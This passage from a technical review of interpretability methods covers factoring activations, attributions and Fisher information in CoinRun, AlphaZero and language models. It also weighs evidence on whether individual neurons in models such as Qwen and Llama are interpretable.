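For comparison, they also factored the activations of the same layer into sixteen components, which included ends of platforms, corners of boxes, the edge of the screen and short walls. With attributions, four components were enough to get buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and agents or enemies moving right. This is the expected benefit of using attributions, since the edge of the screen hardly affects the agent's chances. In both cases most components consisted almost entirely of one channel, so NMF mainly selected channels rather than combining them.

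The components helped explain some unexpected changes in the value estimate. Once it jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the agent, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, resembled a buzzsaw. Other attributions made less sense, as when the buzzsaw component sometimes raised the estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. The researchers suspect that correlated features are responsible. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for coins and subtract 1% for walls, with similar results. In unusual frames, much of the attribution also lay outside all the components, and the researchers displayed this part separately.

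To test the buzzsaw component, they removed it from the network's weights. If $v$ is the component, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

deletes whatever lies along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. They multiplied the next layer's weights by $P$, so that this layer could no longer read the component. (Strictly, $v$ is a direction among attributions and not among activations, but for a component that is nearly a single channel the two coincide.) They did the same for enemies moving left, and ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by what it collided with.

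| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw component removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy component removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the buzzsaw component, the agent ran into buzzsaws on 1,276 levels instead of 37, so later layers must have used the component. If the edit had simply damaged the network, other failures would have risen too. The other edit, which removed the component for enemies moving left, serves as a control because it left buzzsaw failures at 0.36%. Its effect was somewhat less specific, since collisions with enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97. The researchers note that enemies can change direction, so an enemy that the agent failed to see moving left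 may have been moving right when they collided.

The result also shows more than a successful attribution would. The researchers found the component through the value estimate, but collisions depend on the actions the agent chooses, so the network uses the same component to estimate value and to choose actions.

The last row of the table shows that this component carries only part of the agent's information about buzzsaws. When buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent hit them on 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore produced $(12.76-0.37)/(32.20-0.37)$, or about 39%, of the effect of not seeing buzzsaws at all. The network has no connections that skip a layer, so the remaining information about buzzsaws must pass through other directions in the same layer. One of the sixteen activation components responded to both buzzsaws and platforms, so it may carry some of this information. Repeating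 the edit on further directions made the agent only about 50% blind to buzzsaws before its other abilities suffered, as we would expect if the other buzzsaw detectors also have other uses.

An attribution could not have shown this, because it estimates how much the buzzsaw component contributes while everything else stays the same. It does not measure how well the agent would avoid buzzsaws without that component.

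The names of successful components can still be incomplete. The activation component for coins also responded strongly to the velocity display in the top left corner when the agent was running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the frame, so a later layer can use position to distinguish them from the velocity display. Removing the component everywhere would remove its response to both coins and the velocity display.

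### Training on fewer levels

The researchers then trained the same architecture on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two networks for each set size. Two of the researchers judged eight components per network by whether they responded consistently to the same objects and whether the attributions made sense. The table gives averages over both networks, and the last column shows the range over all combinations of network and judge.

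| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Components judged interpretable | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. The researchers looked most closely at the one trained on 100 levels. It seemed to have memorized how much time was left in each level, and its components responded to irrelevant background objects. The researchers propose that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance, which would explain why the researchers found clear components for objects and little of interest in the other layers.

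They call the hypothesis highly unproven and list several flaws in the evidence. The judges did not know how many levels each network was trained on, but they could partly guess, because a memorizing network's value estimate rises smoothly. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. The judgments were also subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge called 53% of the components interpretable and the other 9%.

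Despite these flaws, the comparison is a useful null model. The game, the architecture and the factorization were the same throughout, so none of them can be enough to produce clear components. In the random versions of Pythia, by contrast, components got good descriptions without any training. But an uninterpretable component can still be faithful. For example, if a network infers the time from background objects, a component that responds to those objects describes the network correctly.

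It is uncertain how far the success extends to other networks, because the researchers designed this one to be easy to interpret. Reducing the convolutional layers from twelve to five made the most difference, because it concentrated the object detectors in a single layer. With twelve layers, removing one component from one layer might have had much less effect.

### Chess positions in AlphaZero

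AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without human games. Its network has 20 blocks, each with 256 channels for each of the 64 squares. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied NMF to each block's activations on 10,000 random positions, which form a table of 640,000 rows and 256 columns. They extracted 36 components per block, or 720 in total, and drew each component's coefficients on the chessboard for 50 of the positions.

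Researchers could interpret some of the components. One set seems to show the squares that the player's pieces can reach diagonally, and another does the same for the opponent. In the first block, a component of this kind covers only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right. A component in the third block seems to count the opponent's pieces that can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves for the player. In one position, it was strongly active on a square where the opponent had left a queen undefended.

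McGrath and colleagues say that these readings fit most of the positions displayed, but that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by intervening on the input. The count of attacking pieces would be easy to check, because a program can compute the true count for every square and compare it with the coefficients. One could also add an attacker to the board and see whether the coefficient rises by the expected amount. The component for good moves is more speculative, because "good" has no simple definition to compare it with, and a component that responds to undefended pieces could resemble a list of good moves.

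The architecture also partly explains why the diagonal moves grow gradually. Each convolution combines only neighbouring squares, so the first block cannot relate distant squares, whether or not the network is trained. But the fact that the component follows diagonals and depends on the pieces on them must be the result of training.

Most components in later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of components, that the components may represent something too complex to recognize without understanding earlier blocks, or that later activations may no longer correspond to the square they are stored at. Residual connections encourage this correspondence, but nothing in the network enforces it. The factorization also doesn't show which of the readable components influence AlphaZero's choice of move. CoinRun's sixteen activation components were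 similarly readable, but many hardly affected the value estimate.

### Factoring sensitivity to the weights

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, factor neither activations nor attributions. Their method, NPEFF, describes each example by how the model's predictions would change if its weights changed. For an input $x$ and weights $\theta$, the Fisher information matrix is

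$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\big],$$

and a small change $\delta$ to the weights changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F(x)\,\delta$. If the model uses some of its weights to process an example, changing those weights should change the prediction, and the Fisher matrix records this. NPEFF approximates the matrix for each example $i$ by a sum

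$$F(x_i)\approx\sum_j W_{ij}\,q_jq_j^{\top}, \qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,$$

where every component $q_j$ is a direction in the space of weights. As in semi-NMF, only the coefficients must be non-negative. A simpler variant keeps only the diagonal of each matrix, which consists of averaged squared gradients. These are never negative, so the problem becomes ordinary NMF.

Substituting the sum into the formula for the KL divergence gives

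$$\text{KL}_i \approx \tfrac12\sum_j W_{ij}\,(q_j\cdot\delta)^2.$$

Moving the weights along $q_j$, and perpendicular to the other components, should therefore affect the examples with large coefficients for component $j$ and have little effect on the rest.

Matena and Raffel tested this on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, in four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, assigning questions to topics, recognizing what a user wants, and answering trivia questions. Many components group examples with an obvious theme. One component's strongest examples were trivia questions about the year a famous person died. Human judges found a theme in 78% of the components from the topic task and 90% of those from the trivia task, but in at most 3% of random groups of examples.

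For the perturbation test, they moved the weights along one component at a time and compared the change in predictions on that component's 16 strongest examples with the change on random examples. The table shows the ratio of the two changes, averaged over components with a geometric mean.

| Source of the direction | Sentiment | Topic | User intent | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
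| The same factorization, using only the gradient for the top prediction | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Clusters of those gradients | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| Singular value decomposition of those gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

For NPEFF, the Fisher matrices of the strongest examples were slightly smaller than average, so these examples were not simply easier to disturb. But the test is less independent than it looks, because a large coefficient already means that the Fisher matrix predicts a strong reaction to this direction. The experiment mainly confirms that this prediction holds despite the approximations, which include compressing the gradients with random projections and reconstructing directions in the full weight space. Even a random direction would disturb some examples more than others, and selecting the examples most sensitive to it would produce a ratio above 1.

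The comparison with the singular value decomposition is more informative because both methods have the advantage of selected examples. The singular value decomposition's directions are also perpendicular by construction, but its ratios are much lower. Non-negative coefficients therefore seem to isolate more specific directions than PCA-like methods when both start from the same gradients.

Matena and Raffel also compared NPEFF with a sparse autoencoder trained on SmolLM2's final activations. On the sentiment task, 69% of the NPEFF components had the same predicted label on all 16 of their strongest examples, compared with 10% of the autoencoder's components. Matena and Raffel attribute the difference to information in the activations that is irrelevant to the prediction, like the edge of the screen in CoinRun. This is plausible, but NPEFF is built on gradients of the predictions, which gives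 it an obvious advantage on this measure.

In *NPEFF*, an earlier version of the work, Matena and Raffel applied the method to a 23-layer transformer whose algorithm was known because they had compiled a short program into its weights. The program decides whether one sentence implies another, as "All cows eat grass" implies "Some bovines eat plants". For each component, they searched for a property that the program uses and that the component's 128 strongest examples all share. They found one for 30 of 32 components in one run and for 92 of 128 in another.

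The detailed counts are less impressive. In the smaller run, 20 of the matches were components for a particular object in the first sentence and 5 were for one in the second. Only one component matched the relation that the program must establish, which is that the first object is a kind of the second. The word components are valid, since the program compares individual words on the way to its answer, but they are also the easiest to find. Grouping the inputs by their words would recover them without using the network.

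Matena and Raffel also used NPEFF to examine what a model gains from worked examples in its prompt. On the sentiment task, SmolLM2 was right 63.8% of the time without examples and 91.6% with six. They built a simple classifier from the components of the model without examples, counting a component as positive or negative if at least 75% of the reviews where it was strongest had that label. The classifier was right 88.7% of the time and agreed with the six-example model on 89.0% of reviews. They conclude that, at least here, the examples mostly adapt existing behaviour to the task and teach little that is new. The classifier and the six-example model share some errors, since they would have agreed on only about 82% of reviews if their errors were independent. They may share a mechanism, or some reviews may be hard for any method. Because the classifier was built using the correct labels, its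 accuracy shows that the information was available, but not that the six examples make the model use it in this way.

In the most practical experiment, reported in the earlier version, Matena and Raffel tried to repair BERT, an older language model, by looking for components behind its errors on sentence pairs. One component grouped cases where BERT had wrongly concluded that a yellow shirt was *light* yellow. They perturbed 48 such components, and accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point for four of them. Disrupting a faulty rule does not necessarily restore a correct one, so the lack of a similar gain for the other 44 is not evidence against those components. Matena and Raffel describe the repairs as mostly a proof of concept, and say that their perturbation tests in general fall short of proving that a model implements a particular algorithm.

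## Comparison with the network's own neurons

Most NMF components in the CoinRun network consisted almost entirely of one channel, so an analyst could have found them by inspecting the 32 channels one at a time. Interpretability researchers have mostly assumed that inspecting individual neurons would not work in a language model. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued that it often does. If they are right, there is less reason to fit a dictionary, and any dictionary has to be compared with the individual neurons, which need no fitting.

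### What sets the neuron axes apart

A nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes affect what the network computes. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs $(1,-1)$. ReLU turns these into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt2,0)$, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. Mixing the neurons therefore changes the network, whereas reordering them would not. Using neurons also avoids disagreements between repeated fits, because neurons don't depend on a random seed, a dictionary size or a sample of text.

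In many current language models, a neuron's activation is a product of two factors,

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(v_i\cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the neuron adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector. The first factor is a gate, which is close to zero when $g_i\cdot h$ is strongly negative. The second can have either sign, so the neuron can push along $w_i$ or against it. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's poles and often describe them separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, think of a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

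The neuron axes matter only up to this point, because later layers receive the sum of all the $a_i w_i$ and can read any combination of neurons from it. In an informal note comparing networks to compiled programs, Olah lists both neurons and feature directions as the counterpart of a program's variables, but doesn't say which of the two an analyst should look for.

### Why researchers left neurons

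Few individual neurons seemed interpretable in early studies of language models. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, cites two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

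In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built an artificial layer of 28 edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase (whether an edge goes from dark to light or the reverse), then tested which decomposition methods recovered these three properties. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions with statistically independent coefficients, found all three. PCA missed angle, possibly because its components must be orthogonal, and NMF found none. In the first two layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, ICA found all seven properties that the researchers expected. They had taken that list from a study of individual neurons, so neurons were the standard for judging the components.

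A later paper, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), compared principal components with neurons directly. In the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, another image classifier, explaining 80% of the variance took 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons, about two thirds of those in the layer. In most layers, removing the highest-variance principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of high-variance neurons. Twenty-two people also tried to tell a series of images generated along a component or neuron from a shuffled version of it. On average, they did better with principal components in every layer.

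PCA was bound to win the first comparison, because no other set of 42 directions can explain more variance. The size of the gap still shows that AlexNet's neurons are strongly correlated. But the comparison counts the directions needed across all images, which can be far more than any one image needs. If each of 100 neurons responded equally strongly to a different 1% of images, explaining 80% of the variance would take about 80 neurons, although a single neuron would fully describe each image. The ablation test is uneven because it removes equal numbers of principal components and neurons, and a leading component accounts for much more of the activation than one neuron does.

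In language models, PCA's advantage over neurons was smaller. According to *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, the first 30 or so of 2,048 principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but later ones were not noticeably better than neurons. Sparse dictionary components were more interpretable than both. Part of their advantage came from a learned threshold that removes weak activations, since the neurons in the comparison had no such threshold. Without it, the components were still more interpretable than neurons and random directions.

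### Retrained image models and an audit of Qwen

InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which researchers usually attributed to superposition. Cammarata argues that they misread this early evidence. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

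Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is good evidence against the idea that a network of this size has to pack unrelated things into one neuron. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If superposition were a response to lack of space, neurons in the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated things. The experiment is weaker evidence about networks that researchers have not retrained, since the original InceptionV1 was hard to interpret whatever the cause.

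For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten neuron poles have one main job, though many also have related minor uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many of the minor uses seem to develop during training by what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The last step makes sense given this history, but without it, a list of the texts that activate the neuron would look arbitrary.

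Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before the analyst ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and included only strong activations.

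### Tracing and predicting neurons

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more precise measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of this model has many separate groups of neurons (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

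Activations would be less sparse in randomly rotated axes, where their entries follow a bell curve and the largest 7.8% hold only about 38% of the squared length. Dropping the remaining 62% in every layer would probably do far more damage. But a layer with random weights could also look quite sparse along its neuron axes. If the two factors of a gated neuron are independent random numbers with mean zero, and the gate sets negative values to zero, the largest 7.8% of the products hold about 80% of the squared length. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't show that each neuron has learned a distinct function.

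Tigges and colleagues studied what individual neurons do by tracing their connections. They examined which earlier neurons drive a neuron on a given text and which later neurons use its output, then clustered these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Most of the influence on later parts of the network came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

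AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested these in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It also predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Putting these predictions into the network in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired after its removal. This test covers strong activations.
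- It wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest to pass. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to "Tornado". On random text, a description that mentioned only Colorado would score almost as well as one that mentioned both, because "Tornado" is rare there. The second test is better than the usual interpretability scores because the prediction has to work inside the network.

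Tigges and colleagues also ran baselines with random directions. These are necessary because good descriptions of neurons are evidence that the neuron axes are meaningful only if random directions are harder to describe. About 30% of the components in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoders scored well on interpretability, so some neurons would probably get good descriptions even if their axes had no special meaning, but far fewer than 90% would.

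### What a neuron adds to the output

The objection that neurons respond to unrelated inputs is about what activates them, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at their outputs. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention the name.

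Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure counts only simultaneous contributions, so it does not show that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to more than one. According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, researchers use at least five criteria for a unit with a single meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role. The "John" neuron does not meet the first of these three but arguably meets the other two.

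Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to find out what a neuron writes. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which shows the words that a vector tends to promote. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt this average. Such noise could add unrelated words to a readout or hide a real second meaning. Averaging can also miss cases where later layers use the same vector differently in different contexts. The 1% therefore measures typical effects on words, and a neuron could still have several uses that this readout doesn't distinguish.

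Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This suggests that the vectors $w_i$ could serve as a dictionary for the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 of these vectors in 4,096 dimensions, 112 times as many as could be mutually orthogonal. So even if every neuron had a single meaning, the residual stream could still have superposition.

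Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination, arguing that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do. Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition found fewer active MLP pieces than there are neurons. This supports the argument as long as the method isn't missing or merging rare mechanisms, a common failure in sparse autoencoders.

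The debate about neurons mainly concerns dictionaries for MLP layers, because the residual stream has no neuron axes to compare a dictionary with. The text embeddings that Peng and colleagues decompose into atomic features have none either.

### Do larger models stay sparse?

The 2.9% result comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study kept the strongest neurons and found how many were needed to hold the increase in loss at 2.9%. The table shows the four families of dense models, which have no experts.

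| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls as models get larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises. The largest model needs about 4,600 per layer, compared with the 32 to 150 active components of a typical TopK autoencoder.

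That comparison is unfair to neurons, because an analyst usually substitutes a dictionary in one layer at a time and often accepts a larger loss. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that pruned neurons preserved predictions better than transcoders did. An analyst who wants to explain a single output also needs only the neurons that affect it. According to the reply by inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful. Still, 286,000 neurons per token are far too many to read, so having clear individual neurons is not enough to give a short explanation of a whole prediction.

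For mixture-of-experts models, Tigges and colleagues left out the shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under the original rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the required share to 12%.

The experts' neurons also seem unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two models, much of this apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens into groups, which the router does before they reach the neurons. When inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from K-means clustering, the neurons looked almost as selective. The result may not carry over to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

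In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies can check whether the findings hold for models with non-public architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. The post's larger concern is which texts the results depend on. It suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and asking whether a description predicts more than a person could by reading the prompt. Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers support this concern, because they matched the original network on short familiar strings but failed on longer ones.

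### Facts carried by many neurons

A model may store more facts than it has neurons by representing each fact with a combination of neurons that have broad meanings. A landmark's city, for instance, could follow from one neuron for France, one for towers and one for capitals. There are 161,700 ways to choose three neurons out of 100, so a few neurons can distinguish many facts without each having to take part in several unrelated ones.

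Shone and Dunlap's results are consistent with this. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that the facts are distributed but still readable.

Neurons are harder to test one at a time when a fact is distributed across them. Suppose five neurons each add 0.4 to the score of the right answer, and the network gives that answer if the score is above 1. Removing any one neuron lowers the score from 2 to 1.6, so an analyst who tested them separately would conclude that none is necessary. But removing any three lowers it to 0.8 and changes the answer. To measure the neurons' combined effect, the analyst has to treat them as a single component spread over several neurons.

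### When a spread-out component is real

Readable neurons weaken the argument that an analyst must fit a dictionary because the network's own units make no sense. They do not show that the dictionary's components are artifacts. Take the two neurons that compute an absolute value,

$$a = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = a + b.$$

One neuron responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones, so each is easy to interpret. But if the next layer uses only $y$, it depends on the component of the activations along $(1,1)$, which weights both neurons equally. Changing the activations from $(0.7, 0)$ to $(0.4, 0.3)$ does not change the output, so the next layer does not distinguish the two neurons. An analyst needs the neurons to explain how the network computes $|x|$, and the component to explain what the network does with the result.

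Other components may group neurons only because they tend to be active on the same texts. An analyst can test for this by changing the activations of the grouped neurons while keeping the component's coefficient the same. If the output changes, later layers use information that the component leaves out. A fitted component should also predict the effects of such interventions better than an equally short list of neurons. Many studies in which sparse autoencoders did well did not include that comparison. *MIB* did, and found that autoencoder components were no better overall than selected plain dimensions.

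Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained methods. Neurons chosen from their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore a useful baseline for trained methods.

### Groups of neurons

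Semi-NMF, as Shafran and colleagues use it, lies between single neurons and freely chosen directions. Each component is a small group of neurons in one MLP layer. The nonlinearity still acts on individual neurons, but the interpretation is assigned to the group. Steering models with these groups works well, and the components for days of the week showed that parts of a group can have their own roles.

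A group found by semi-NMF does not show that its members lack individual meanings. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, and Shafran and colleagues fit at most 400 components. If every neuron had its own job, the method would still have to combine them. If the winner-take-all step keeps 1% of the entries, each component has 143 neurons, even where one would do. An analyst could check how many really matter by computing

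$$\frac{\left(\sum_i f_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i f_i^4}$$

for a component with entries $f_i$. The result is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and $n$ if it is spread evenly over $n$.

The fit also does not always determine whether to use neurons or groups, as the two exact factorizations of the table with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ showed. How later layers use the neurons can settle the choice. If the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and both neurons have an activation of 0.8, the output is 0.6, but either neuron alone gives 0. A list of what each neuron does by itself would miss this effect, so the group is a better unit of explanation here. If the next layer only adds the two contributions and passes on the sum, naming the group shortens the description but adds nothing about the mechanism.
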